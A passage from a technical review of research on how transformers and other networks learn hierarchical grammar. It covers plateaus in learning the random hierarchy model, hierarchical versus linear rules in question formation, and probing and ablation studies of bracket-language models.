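The last phrase is the third part of a larger phrase. If the model can infer the hidden symbols for the other two parts, about two possible parents remain. With N = 2, the formula gives 1.42 candidates, or 0.35 nats. At the top level, the model can use the rest of the string to narrow down the larger phrase in the same way. Putting N = 1.42 into the formula gives 1.30 candidates, or 0.26 nats.

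| Plateau | Predicted error (nats) | Equivalent number of choices | Hidden symbol that becomes decodable |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.21 | 3.4 | None needed |
| Second | 0.69 | 2.0 | Parent of symbols 22–24 |
| Third | 0.35 | 1.4 | Parent of symbols 19–21 |
| Fourth | 0.26 | 1.3 | Ancestor of symbols 1–9 |

The plateau heights are approximate because the first two formulas use the average number of candidates, which is accurate only when vf is large, and here vf is 2. Averaging over the actual distribution of that number gives about 1.31 and 0.91 nats. The order of the plateaus stays the same, and Parley reports that the model's early error agreed well with his prediction for the first plateau.

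The last column comes from linear probes. Parley saved copies of the model after 1,024, 16,384, 262,144 and 2,097,152 training steps, one for each plateau. He trained the probes to read three hidden symbols from the vector at the last position of each phrase. Each symbol became decodable at the plateau that required it. The parent of symbols 22–24 became decodable before the parent of symbols 19–21, although both are at the same level of the tree. This explains the second plateau, where the model can identify the last phrase as a triple but cannot yet work out its parent. So "lower levels first" is slightly too coarse, because distance from the predicted symbol also matters.

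The match in timing makes it likely that each hidden symbol enables the next drop in error. Ablating the symbol to see whether the error returned to the previous plateau would be a stronger test, but Parley did not do this. He also ran all the experiments on a single grammar. According to his theory, random grammars of this kind behave much alike, even with only eight symbols per level.

### How the layers divide the work

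Parley's probes also show where in the network each piece of information becomes available. Early in training, when the model used only the last few symbols, the first few layers did nearly all the useful computation. In fully trained models with six or twelve layers, the probes could decode the highest of the three hidden symbols from around the middle layer onward.

He then trained a probe at every layer to predict the last symbol from the vector at the last position of the input. In the second half of the network, the probes' predictions improved with each layer until they were nearly optimal. Parley reads the first half as the upward pass of the inside-outside algorithm, which builds phrases, and the second half as the downward pass, which uses them to narrow down the missing symbol. The results fit this division well, but another procedure that first gathers context and then applies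 it would produce a similar pattern.

When Parley trained models only on strings made of triples, phrase boundaries were always in the same places, and three layers were enough for three levels of rules. A probe could make the best prediction possible with one level of rules after the first layer, with two levels after the second, and with all three after the third. These models were organised differently, with no separate second half that turned phrases into a prediction.

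On the varying trees, three-layer models fell short of the optimum even after Parley gave them about as many parameters as the six-layer model, tried different training settings and continued training for about 10 million steps. Six-layer models reached the optimum, and twelve-layer models did almost no better. Three-layer models learned the fixed tree easily, so the extra layers seem to be needed for finding boundaries and resolving ambiguity, not just for representing three levels.

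### When the levels arrive together

Whether a model learns the levels in separate stages depends on the grammar as well as on the depth of the tree. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, trained two-layer transformers on four-symbol strings generated by two levels of rules. In their grammars, every symbol can become any pair of symbols, with random probabilities, and one setting controls how unequal those probabilities are. In a *dense* grammar, many pairs are reasonably likely for each symbol, while in a *sparse* one, a handful of pairs have nearly all the probability.

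On dense grammars, the transformer first learned to predict the fourth symbol from the third, which has the same parent. With a vocabulary of 48 symbols, it then needed roughly a thousand times as many steps to learn to use the first two. The number of steps was proportional to V, the vocabulary size, for the first stage and to V³ for the second, so the plateau grows longer as the vocabulary grows. On sparse grammars, the model learned both levels in one drop, after a number of steps roughly proportional to √V. Relative to the first stage, the first two symbols carried more information in the sparse grammar than in the dense one, so the top level was no less useful there.

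The formula for the random hierarchy model supports the same conclusion. Each level takes m² times as much data to learn as the one below it, where m is the number of rules per symbol. With eight rules that is a factor of 64, but with two it is only four, and the stages of learning begin to overlap.

The training procedure also affects how fast models learn. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta derived the √V and V rates from a simple table of predictions trained with Adam, a common procedure that takes smaller steps when its signal is noisy. Plain gradient descent would give V and V² instead. They found the same rates in transformers trained on a grammar with only one level, so these rates do not come from the hierarchy. They did not derive the V³ rate of the second stage, and left open whether it follows from the correlation account.

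*Unraveling Syntax* reports that small transformers learn the parts of a grammar in parallel. It divides a grammar into *subgrammars*, each of which consists of some hidden symbols and all the rules needed to expand them. If a sentence always has three phrases, A, B and C, and they share no hidden symbols, each phrase has its own subgrammar. The paper proves that a model's extra error on the whole language, compared with the exact probabilities, is a sum:

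extra error = error within A + error within B + error within C.

If the expansion of S contains copies of S, the sum grows by a factor of 1/(1 − R), where R is the average number of copies. For example, in a grammar where S becomes *x* with probability p and otherwise becomes *(S and S)*, the factor is 1.25 when p is 0.9 and 5 when p is 0.6. The formula assumes that the model treats a subgrammar the same way wherever it occurs.

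A model could reduce the terms of the sum one after another or all together, so the sum alone doesn't determine the order of learning. The paper shows that a model will learn the parts in parallel if a training step that improves one part never makes another worse. In its experiments with small transformers, the errors in all the subgrammars fell together throughout training. These models may satisfy the condition because they have far more parameters than their tiny grammars require, but the researchers have not checked.

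The paper describes its results as in "striking contrast" to those of Cagnetta and Wyart, and leaves reconciling them to future work. It notes that, unlike theirs, its grammars can be recursive and its models predict every symbol instead of only the last. The two accounts do not conflict over phrases that stand side by side. Under the correlation account, a model learns small phrases before large ones, but it need not finish learning one phrase before starting on the one beside it.

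The paper also reports parallel learning for nested subgrammars. This seems to conflict more directly with learning the levels in order, but the model could still be doing so, because the error of an outer subgrammar includes the errors of everything inside it. If a model learned only the innermost phrases, the error of every subgrammar around them would fall at the same time. To test whether the model learns the levels in order, researchers would have to measure how well it uses each level's own rules, or compare its predictions with the best ones possible from a limited stretch of context, as Cagnetta and Wyart did.

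The choice of grammars probably matters as well. *Unraveling Syntax* uses small, unambiguous grammars written by hand, and Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta found that models learn the levels together when a grammar has few rules per symbol. Predicting every symbol could also hide the steps, because different positions depend on different levels and averaging over them would blur their separate drops in loss. However, restricting training to the last symbol does not seem necessary for seeing the levels learned in sequence. Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained transformers to fill in missing symbols and also found that the networks learned longer-range correlations later. Nobody has yet trained a model on all positions of a dense, many-levelled grammar and separated the contributions of the levels. Doing so would settle most of the disagreement.

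*Unraveling Syntax* also tests the effect of imposing an order, by training a model on one subgrammar before the full language. The model kept its ability on that subgrammar whether the subgrammar's phrase came at the beginning, middle or end of the string. Training on the subgrammar first lowered the final error of some two-layer models, but not of four-layer models. It also made separately trained models more alike. On a grammar resembling Python, the similarity between the attention layers of different two-layer models rose from 0.249 to 0.303 on a scale from 0 to 1. The order of the training data can therefore affect which internal solution a model reaches, even when it hardly changes the model's performance.

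### Transformers and convolutional networks

Convolutional networks learn the fixed-tree random hierarchy model from less data than transformers do. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* attributes this to *weight sharing*, in which a convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position. The grammar also uses the same rules at every position, so once a convolutional network can recognise the parents of pairs near the last symbol, where correlations are strongest, it can recognise them everywhere. It can then use the correlations between the last symbol and distant hidden symbols, which are stronger than those between the last symbol and the distant text itself. A transformer has to learn to recognise parents from the weak correlations at each distance.

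For the transformer, the data requirement is the Pₕ given above. For the convolutional network, it is v mʰ⁺¹ / (1 − f). With 16 symbols per level and four rules per symbol, the predictions are:

| Height of common ancestor | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,400 strings | about 1,400 strings |
| 3 | about 22,000 | about 5,500 |
| 4 | about 350,000 | about 22,000 |

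For this grammar, the theory predicts that a transformer needs 16 times as much data to cut its remaining error to a quarter, while a convolutional network needs only four times as much. The measured learning curves matched both predictions. The researchers had trained the two networks with different procedures, so they also trained a transformer with the convolutional network's procedure. This delayed its progress by a constant factor but did not change the rate.

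To isolate the cause, they tested *locally connected* networks, which group neighbouring symbols as convolutional networks do but learn a separate filter for each position. These matched the convolutional networks for the first two drops in error, then slowed to the transformer's rate. The convolutional networks' later advantage therefore came mainly from sharing weights across positions rather than from reading neighbouring symbols together. The convolutional networks also had an advantage that no network would have on ordinary text, because their designers had matched the filters to the positions of the phrases.

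The gap is smaller when phrases vary in length and the task is to name the root. In *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics*, transformers and convolutional networks needed data that grew at the same rate with the size of the grammar. A likely reason is that every symbol in the text is equally far below the root, so weight sharing cannot start from a nearby, stronger correlation. The amounts of data still differed by constant factors. With three levels, a network with separate filters for pairs and triples needed far less data than a transformer, and an ordinary convolutional network needed an amount in between.

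## When does a model learn the nested rule instead of a shortcut?

Networks trained on the grammars in the previous section could keep lowering their error only by learning more of the tree. In English, however, a rule based on word order often gives the same answers as a rule based on phrases, so a model that fits its training data could have learned either. To find out which one a model learns, researchers train it only on examples where both rules give the same answer, then test it on sentences where the answers differ.

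### Two rules for forming a question

English speakers can turn a statement into a yes/no question by moving an *auxiliary*, a helping verb such as *do* or *does*, to the front. "The zebra does chuckle" becomes "Does the zebra chuckle?" The hierarchical rule is to move the auxiliary of the main clause, which requires knowing how the words group into phrases. A linear rule, moving whichever auxiliary comes first, works equally well here. The results differ when the subject contains a clause of its own:

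| | |
|---|---|
| Statement | Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle. |
| Move the main auxiliary | Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle? |
| Move the first auxiliary | Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle? |

Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear questions like these but still learn the correct rule, so they must have an innate bias towards rules based on phrases. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, turned this argument into a test for neural networks. They generated 100,000 training examples from a small grammar. A marker after each statement told the network whether to copy it or turn it into a question. In the question examples, the subject never contained a clause, so both rules fitted all of them. The network saw subjects containing clauses only in statements it had to copy.

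In each of the 10,000 test examples, the network had to turn a statement like the one about the zebras into a question. This is an *out-of-distribution* test, because its inputs differ systematically from the training data. The two auxiliaries in each test sentence are different, so the first word of the network's question shows which one it moved. McCoy and colleagues scored only this word because their networks often made unrelated mistakes later in the sentence. A network that always moves the main auxiliary scores 100%, and one that always moves the first auxiliary scores 0%.

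Another task is to change a sentence from the past tense to the present. "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" should become "My zebra behind the peacocks smiles", because the verb agrees with its subject, *zebra*. If the verb agreed with the nearest noun, *peacocks*, it would be *smile*. In the training examples for this task, both rules give the same verb form.

McCoy and colleagues tested recurrent networks, and only networks built around each sentence's correct parse tree followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks. The others' behaviour depended on design details with no clear link to grammar, and on the *random seed*, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. In one design, accuracy on the question test ranged from 17% to 90% across seeds. Petty and Frank (2021) later reported that transformers learned the linear rule.

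### Training long past perfect accuracy

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, showed that researchers had often stopped training too early, when accuracy stopped improving on new examples of the same kind as the training data. At that point, the transformers in this study averaged less than 40% on the question test, but by the end of 300,000 training steps they averaged nearly 90%. On the tense test, the average rose from less than 50% to nearly 80%.

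Murty and colleagues call this *structural grokking*. In 2022, Power and colleagues used *grokking* to describe networks that memorise their training data and only much later handle new examples of the same kind. Murty and colleagues' models handled such examples early on, but the rule they applied to unfamiliar sentences changed later. Models trained on Dyck-(20, 10) showed a similar delay on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets did not appear in the training data.

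Depth also affected whether models learned the nested rule. Murty and colleagues trained ten seeds at each of five depths, from 2 to 10 layers. Most seeds succeeded at intermediate depths, while very shallow and very deep models rarely or never did. Differences in training error do not explain this, since on the question task the error levelled off after about 10,000 steps and ended at about the same value at every depth.

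They also measured how closely each model's computation followed a tree. If a network builds each phrase from its own words, the vector for *my walrus* should be much the same with or without the rest of the sentence. For a sentence S and a tree T, they calculated

D(S, T) = Σₚ d(vector for p within S, vector for p on its own),

where p runs over the phrases in T and d is the distance between two vectors. A model's score is the average D over possible trees minus the D of the tree that best fits the model. A high score means that one tree describes the computation much better than trees in general do.

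The score rose during training and was highest at the depth that generalised best. The size of the weights and the sharpness of the attention patterns did not identify that depth. But this comparison covered only three depths per task. The best-fitting trees also came close to the correct parse trees in all these models, including those that failed the test, so a model can evidently process a sentence in a roughly tree-like way and still move the wrong verb.

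### Two rules in one network

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) found evidence of both the hierarchical rule and the linear one in the same network, so the late improvement may not mean that one replaces the other. They searched a transformer with 48 attention heads for subsets of heads that followed one rule or the other, without changing the model's weights.

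After 15,000 steps, the full model scored 30% on the question test. Keeping only heads that did well on 100 of the test sentences left a subnetwork that scored 100% on the test. Keeping only heads that did well on the training data but badly on those 100 sentences left a subnetwork that scored 0% on the test but still scored 100% on new examples like those in the training data.

They repeated the search every 1,000 steps. A linear subnetwork appeared around step 6,000 and a hierarchical one around step 9,000, when the full model scored only 5%. They could still find both late in training, although the full model had moved towards the hierarchical rule.

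Two checks suggest that the search, although guided by test sentences, did not create a rule that the network had not learned. The search failed on networks with random weights. It also tried 128 configurations without finding a linear subnetwork after Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule. When they instead added examples that fit only the linear rule, the search found no hierarchical subnetwork. The two subnetworks therefore seem to coexist because the training data are ambiguous.

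Models with one head per layer are an exception. They averaged about 70% on the test, but the search found neither subnetwork. With only six heads to keep or remove, the search may have been too coarse to separate the rules.

### Which examples teach the hierarchical rule

Many of the networks that failed in earlier studies were trained to predict only the output sentence. A language model is trained to predict every word, including those in the input statement. Ahuja and colleagues compared language modelling with four other training objectives on five tasks, and only language modelling gave good results on all five. On English questions, it averaged about 75% over five seeds. When they trained the same kind of model but ignored its errors on the input, the best average at any model size was 60%, although some of these models did as well as language models on two other tasks.

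Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, traced the hierarchical rule to training sentences with *centre embedding*, where a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Other sentences, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", have the extra clause at the end. Qin and colleagues varied which statements the model had to copy and trained models from 50 random seeds on each version. No model learned the hierarchical rule for questions without centre-embedded statements, but most did when all the copied statements were centre-embedded.

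Copying statements teaches a model how to form questions, possibly because a language model also has to predict the statement as it reads it. To predict *does* in the second unicorn sentence, it must connect the verb to a distant subject. A model trained only to predict the output can copy the verb instead. This would explain why both the training objective and the centre-embedded statements matter, although neither study tested this directly.

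*Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (Ferry, Ching and Kawai, 2023) reports a related effect in transformers trained to fill in hidden tokens on a grid. The tokens formed small objects, some of which combined into larger ones. When training hid only scattered tokens, the models could usually infer each one from the rest of its small object, and they did not form linearly decodable representations of the larger objects. When training also hid whole small objects, the models did form these representations, most clearly at the hidden positions.

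DeBERTa's lower probe scores near the top of the cfg3 trees fit the same pattern. In question formation, the linear rule correctly forms every question in the training data, and the pressure to learn hierarchy comes from the statements.

### Mixed data and diversity

Qin and colleagues also mixed centre-embedded statements with simpler ones in five different proportions. All the models were perfect on the training distribution, but in many runs, accuracy on the test questions kept fluctuating. The runs that settled always ended with test accuracy close to 100% or 0%, and with some mixtures, the seed determined which. An average can hide such differences between seeds. For example, the 75% average that Ahuja and colleagues report for English questions includes some seeds that scored 100% and others that scored less.

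Qin and colleagues think this competition between sentence types also explains structural grokking. If one type dominates, the model learns the corresponding rule without a long transition, but if both are present, training can remain unstable and the model may switch rules late.

The variety of sentences matters separately from their type. In one experiment, all the copied statements were centre-embedded, and only the number of different parse trees among them varied:

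| Different trees | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable; the hierarchical rule works only on familiar structures |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable |
| 50 or more | Stable; the hierarchical rule works generally |

When 99% of the statements were of the simpler type, the same three stages appeared, but the models with the most varied data learned the linear rule. Data diversity therefore encourages models to learn a general rule but does not determine which one.

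Ahuja and colleagues suggest that diversity also affects which grammar is the simplest explanation of the data. They wrote grammars for a simpler agreement task and scored each on

log P(grammar) + log P(data | grammar).

The first term penalises grammars with many symbols and rules, and the second rewards a good fit. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 sentence types | Fit, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
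|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| List of memorised sentence types | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any word class can follow any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 sentence types, the linear grammar fits the data slightly better but needs many more rules, so the hierarchical grammar has the best combined score for fit and simplicity. Transformers trained on these data chose the hierarchical verb form almost every time. With 12 types, the grammar with no agreement rule has the best combined score, and transformers chose the hierarchical form only about half the time.

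The match is suggestive, but it rests on two datasets. The hierarchical grammar also beats the linear one on the smaller dataset, so comparing only those two grammars would have given the wrong prediction. Ahuja and colleagues present the result as a correlation and do not claim that the models contain these grammars.

### Adding a stack to the transformer

*Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025) changes the architecture instead of the data, replacing ordinary attention in one or two layers with a stack. In the more powerful version, the layer keeps a weighted record of all possible sequences of stack operations, so it is not limited to one parse.

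They also measured the probability that a model produces the whole question correctly, a stricter test than first-word accuracy. A transformer with one stack layer averaged 32%, whereas models in earlier work typically scored 0%. A standard transformer of similar size usually began the question with the main auxiliary, but its complete questions followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. First-word accuracy can therefore overstate how much of the hierarchical rule a model has learned. On the tense task, all the transformers, including those with a stack, still favoured the linear rule.

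### Why training accuracy cannot identify the rule

Researchers cannot use accuracy on a distribution to distinguish two rules that give the same answer to every input in it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, demonstrate this with 270 small transformers trained to accept or reject strings of one bracket type. Every training string was either correctly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could classify them all by checking whether the numbers were equal. The test strings, such as `))((`, had equal numbers of each bracket, but in an incorrect order.

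All 270 models scored at least 99% on the training distribution. 66 models accepted every test string, as the counting rule predicts, and only 28 rejected at least 90% of them. None of the one-layer models learned the nesting rule. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, made two-layer models more likely to learn nesting but three-layer models more likely to count. In some cases, changing only the seed shifted test accuracy by more than 90 percentage points.

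These results and those on question formation suggest that the training data determine which rules are worth learning, while the objective, the architecture and chance affect which of them a network learns. They do not support the idea that one rule is simplest for every network.

Eighteen of the one-layer models followed neither rule on the test strings. They accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. This shortcut would have failed on about half of the incorrect strings in the training distribution, so the models cannot have relied on it there. So even if we correctly understand how a model handles its training distribution, we may not be able to predict what it does on other inputs.

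A model's internals can provide evidence that its accuracy does not, but not every measure of them is useful. Liu (2025), in *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, trained transformers on the random hierarchy model and measured how much each layer's attention depended on the tokens' relationships in the parse tree. The average score rose from 0.1 to between 0.5 and 0.6 in the first 5,000 steps, while the models were mainly memorising. The models succeeded on new combinations of rules only after about 15,000 steps. By then the score was steady in models that fill in missing symbols and falling slightly in left-to-right models, so it did not indicate when the models would begin to generalise. Liu argues that the layers' division of labour supports this generalisation, but acknowledges that only interventions could show it.

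Li and colleagues had more success with individual attention heads. In some models, a head distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the other positions in the string. They identified these heads using only strings from the training distribution. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the badly nested test strings. However, they found no such head in about a third of the models that rejected most of these strings. In 79 question-forming models, a similar sign was right 76% of the time and missed 15% of the models that followed the hierarchical rule.

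However, a head that predicts the rule does not necessarily help the model apply it. When Li and colleagues forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, some bracket models became worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as expected, but others became better, even though their heads also tracked the nesting.

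## Does the model use the structure that probes find?

The high probe scores for the cfg3 grammars do not show whether those models use the structure that the probes found. Other studies have tested this for different models by removing or changing a variable that a probe can decode and measuring the effect on the models' predictions.

### Two early warnings about probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probe to predict it. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising each word and storing its label. They define

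selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random labels.

On vectors from ELMo, a linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so we can learn much less about ELMo from its high accuracy. The two measures also ranked ELMo's layers differently, with slightly higher accuracy on the first layer but higher selectivity on the second.

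*Control tasks* like this one remain a standard baseline for probes (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability), but they do not test whether the model uses what it encodes.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly in BERT. They fitted a linear probe for a property, removed the probe's directions from the vectors, fitted a new probe to what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. They then checked whether BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. These are the percentages for removal at the last layer:

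| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, fine categories | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse categories | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can identify phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer far more accurately than guessing, which would be right about 59% of the time, yet removing this information did not harm the model's performance. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from removal. The random control matters most in the first row, because removing the fine categories took out 585 of the 768 dimensions, and removing that many random directions also did serious damage.

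In this test, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about phrase boundaries from the last layer still lowered prediction accuracy by only about one percentage point. Removing it from the middle layers lowered accuracy the most, although the effect was small for phrase starts. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in its middle layers and still encode them in the last layer without using them there.

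### Depth and distance in bracket models

Nobody has a complete list of the variables a model needs for English, but the list for bracket strings is short. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on Dyck-(20, 10) and on four harder languages with up to 40 bracket types and depths up to 18. The models scored between 98.2% and 100% on the main measure, *long-distance accuracy*, which is the share of correct predictions for closing brackets at least 10 positions after their opening bracket.

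The probes tested for three variables: the depth, the distance between two brackets in the parse tree, and the type of the last unclosed bracket. In one Dyck-(20, 10) model, the depth probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, and the distance probe's had a correlation of 0.35 with the true distance. On strings longer or deeper than those used to fit the probes, these correlations fell to between 0.18 and 0.38. The probe for the type of the last unclosed bracket was right every time, even on those strings. The attention pattern also showed which bracket this was, because the second layer's head gave it about 98% or more of its attention. Evenly spread attention would have given it less than 2%.

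The interventions separated the variables much more sharply:

| Intervention | Drop in long-distance accuracy |
|---|---|
| Remove the depth direction | 0 |
| Remove two directions of the distance probe | 0.000 |
| Remove two random directions | 0.197 |
| Cut the attention link to the last unclosed bracket | 0.967 |
| Cut a random attention link | 0.014 |

The distance results and their random control come from Dyck-(20, 10), and the others from the harder languages. Cutting the link left those models with an accuracy of between 2% and 5%, about chance for 20 to 40 bracket types, so they evidently had no other source for the type. Cutting a random link is a weak comparison, because a head that puts 98% of its attention on one bracket loses little when any other link is cut.

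Sharma and colleagues used activation patching to find where in the model the opening bracket's type reaches the position that predicts the closing bracket. They replaced an opening bracket with one of another type, so that the model predicted the wrong closing bracket, and then copied vectors from the original run into the predicting position. Copying them before the second layer's attention had essentially no effect, while copying them afterwards completely restored the right answer. They note that the complete recovery was inevitable, because no later step moves information between positions. The failure before the second layer's attention is more informative, because it shows that the bracket's type had not yet reached that position.

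One further model reached similar accuracy with the lookup in its first layer instead, so the same training can produce different attention patterns.

The researchers repeated the experiment on artificial English sentences with one subject, up to three prepositional phrases and a final verb. Four models chose the right verb form more than 99% of the time. Cutting the second layer's link from the verb to the subject reduced three of them to chance accuracy. The fourth also used a link in its first layer, and failed when the researchers cut both links.

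This supports the finding about attention better than the finding about unused variables. A probe could decode the subject's grammatical number, and the models clearly needed it. The variable meant to correspond to depth is the number of nouns between subject and verb. The evidence that the models don't use this variable is that a probe for it failed on unfamiliar sentences, and Sharma and colleagues do not report removing it.

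### The same directions help to steer attention

An appendix to the bracket study complicates its main result. To compute an attention score, the model compares a *query* from the position that reads with a *key* from the position it might read from. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from only the queries and keys, attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 with eight directions removed and by 0.89 with 32. They conclude that the attention mechanism probably does use the decoded structure. They compared these drops with those from the earlier ablations but not with drops from removing random directions, so part of the effect may come from removing any directions.

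The two findings are compatible if the model uses depth before the ablations remove it. The probes read the vectors after the last layer. If the main ablations also removed directions there, attention had already found the bracket, and the test showed only that the output step does not need depth or distance. In the two-layer construction by Yao and colleagues, the second layer finds the innermost open bracket by comparing depths. A model that ran this algorithm could lose its depth direction after the last layer and still choose every closing bracket correctly. This explanation is an inference from the design of the experiment. Testing it would require removing depth between the two layers and running the second layer on the altered vectors.

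### Models that only have to count

In other bracket languages, removing a depth direction severely harms the model's performance. In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) studied languages that a model can handle by counting. One is Dyck-1, which has a single bracket type. The others, called Shuffle-k, interleave k such strings, each with its own bracket type. For example, `([)]` belongs to Shuffle-2 because the round and square brackets each balance, although they are not nested correctly. Linear probes could decode a separate depth for each type. Their selectivity was 48.8 points for Dyck-1 and 85.8 for one of the six counts in Shuffle-6. Tiwari and colleagues did not say whether the models used these counts.

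Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, added the missing intervention, using a model with one layer and four heads that predicts which symbols may come next. Singh fitted a probe for the depth of one bracket type, found the single direction that most influenced the probe's output, and removed it from the model's final vectors. The share of strings that the model handled without error fell to almost zero. Removing random directions had no effect.

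That score magnifies small failures. A model that was right at 90% of positions, with independent errors, would complete a 30-symbol string without a mistake only about 4% of the time. Accuracy per position fell far less. Singh also passed the altered vectors to the output layer without rerunning any of the transformer. The experiment therefore shows that the output layer reads the depth direction, but not how the network computes depth or whether attention uses it.

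### Counting and retrieval

The results most likely differ because the models had to output different things. In Shuffle-k, a closing bracket may come next exactly when the count for its type is above zero, so the output layer has to use the counts. In a language with typed brackets, the count doesn't determine which closing bracket is correct. The depth is 2 after both `([` and `((`, but the first must be closed with `]` and the second with `)`, so the model has to retrieve the type from an earlier position.

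Depth still determines when a typed string may end and when another bracket may open, but long-distance accuracy measures neither decision. A model could score 100% without using depth at all in its output. If this explanation is right, each ablation gave the result to expect from its scoring rule. Neither study tested the explanation. One test would be to remove depth from a typed-bracket model and check whether it still predicts correctly when a string may end.

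Counts and types can both be stored in fragile directions when a model has to report them. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained four-layer models on the same bracket strings but with different targets. Some had to report the depth, and others the type of either the innermost open bracket or the next valid closing bracket. Jiang then removed the direction that a probe had found and recorded the damage at the most sensitive layer. Transformers trained on depth lost 71% to 78% of their accuracy above chance, and those trained on types lost 72% to 95%.

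The training target also affected what probes could find. Just before the last layer, a probe identified the type of the innermost open bracket with 96% accuracy in transformers trained to report it. In transformers trained to report depth, the probe's accuracy was 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. So a small network does not necessarily keep every variable that can be computed from its input. In models with 1.4 billion parameters, this difference disappeared when Jiang compared them at equal task accuracy.

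### How ablation can mislead

Sharma and colleagues also removed the direction for the type of the last unclosed bracket from the residual stream. This did much less damage than cutting the attention link, so they concluded that the model uses the type in its attention pattern rather than in the residual stream. But the model computes its prediction from the residual stream, so the type must be there when the model chooses a bracket. A better explanation is that the ablation left most of the information about the type in place.

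Jiang studied transformers and four other kinds of network on three tasks: bracket depth, the parity of a string of zeros and ones, and the result of a series of permutations. After removing a probe's direction, Jiang fitted a new probe to the altered vectors. In 58 of 60 trained models, the new probe performed within two percentage points of the old one.

Removing a probe's direction may cause a large drop in accuracy or none, but neither result shows whether the model depends on the variable. Suppose a model stores a variable y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), so a new probe can still find y. If the rest of the network reads the first number, accuracy collapses even though y is still available. If it reads the second, accuracy doesn't change even though the network depends on y.

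This affects both results in the bracket comparison. Singh infers from the collapse that the model had no second copy of the depth, but a model with an unused second copy would collapse in the same way. Removing depth or distance had no effect in the typed-bracket models, but this may be because another copy survived.

Jiang therefore used the repeated removal from amnesic probing and compared it with removing the same number of random directions. On parity and permutations, removing one direction had eliminated at most 4.9% of accuracy above chance. Repeated removal eliminated between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, while random removal eliminated at most 3.9%. In those nine cases, the networks needed variables that had looked irrelevant when only one direction was removed. The exception was a non-transformer network that kept solving the parity task after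 no linear probe could find the answer at that layer.

Repeated removal deletes only the information that a linear probe can detect. For bracket depth, it reached its cap of 100 out of 128 directions without finishing, and removing 100 random directions also lowered the transformer's performance by 59%. The comparison was clear with 32 directions, where removing the probe's directions lowered performance by 83% and removing random ones lowered it by 4%.

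The choice of layer can make it seem that a model does not use a direction when it does. Jiang fine-tuned Mamba-130M, a pretrained network that uses a running state in place of attention, to report bracket depth. A probe was most accurate at the last layer, where removing the direction it found reduced accuracy above chance by 0.7%. Removing the direction four layers earlier reduced it by 46%. In the small models, several layers often tied at 100% probe accuracy, so choosing the most accurate layer selected one layer in some runs and the next layer in others. Removing the direction reduced accuracy by 12% to 14% at one of these layers and had no effect at the other.

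Removing a probe's direction is also uninformative if the model's vectors hardly vary along it, because the removal changes almost nothing, regardless of what the network uses. This can happen when researchers rescale each coordinate before fitting a probe, as they often do, and then convert the result back to the original scale. For Mamba-130M on parity, the model's vectors varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, and removing the probe's direction reduced performance by 0.02%. Removing up to 256 directions reduced performance by 89%.

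Random controls need the same care. In Jiang's models, removing one random direction did almost no damage. In the typed-bracket models, removing two caused a drop of 20 percentage points, probably because vectors of 64 numbers that must distinguish 20 bracket types have little spare capacity. Removing the two distance directions did less harm than removing two random ones, which suggests that the distance directions lie in a part of the vector that the output step barely uses. Removing 16 distance directions caused an average drop of 32 points, compared with 63 for 16 random ones, but the distance result varied so much between runs that its average is not very informative.

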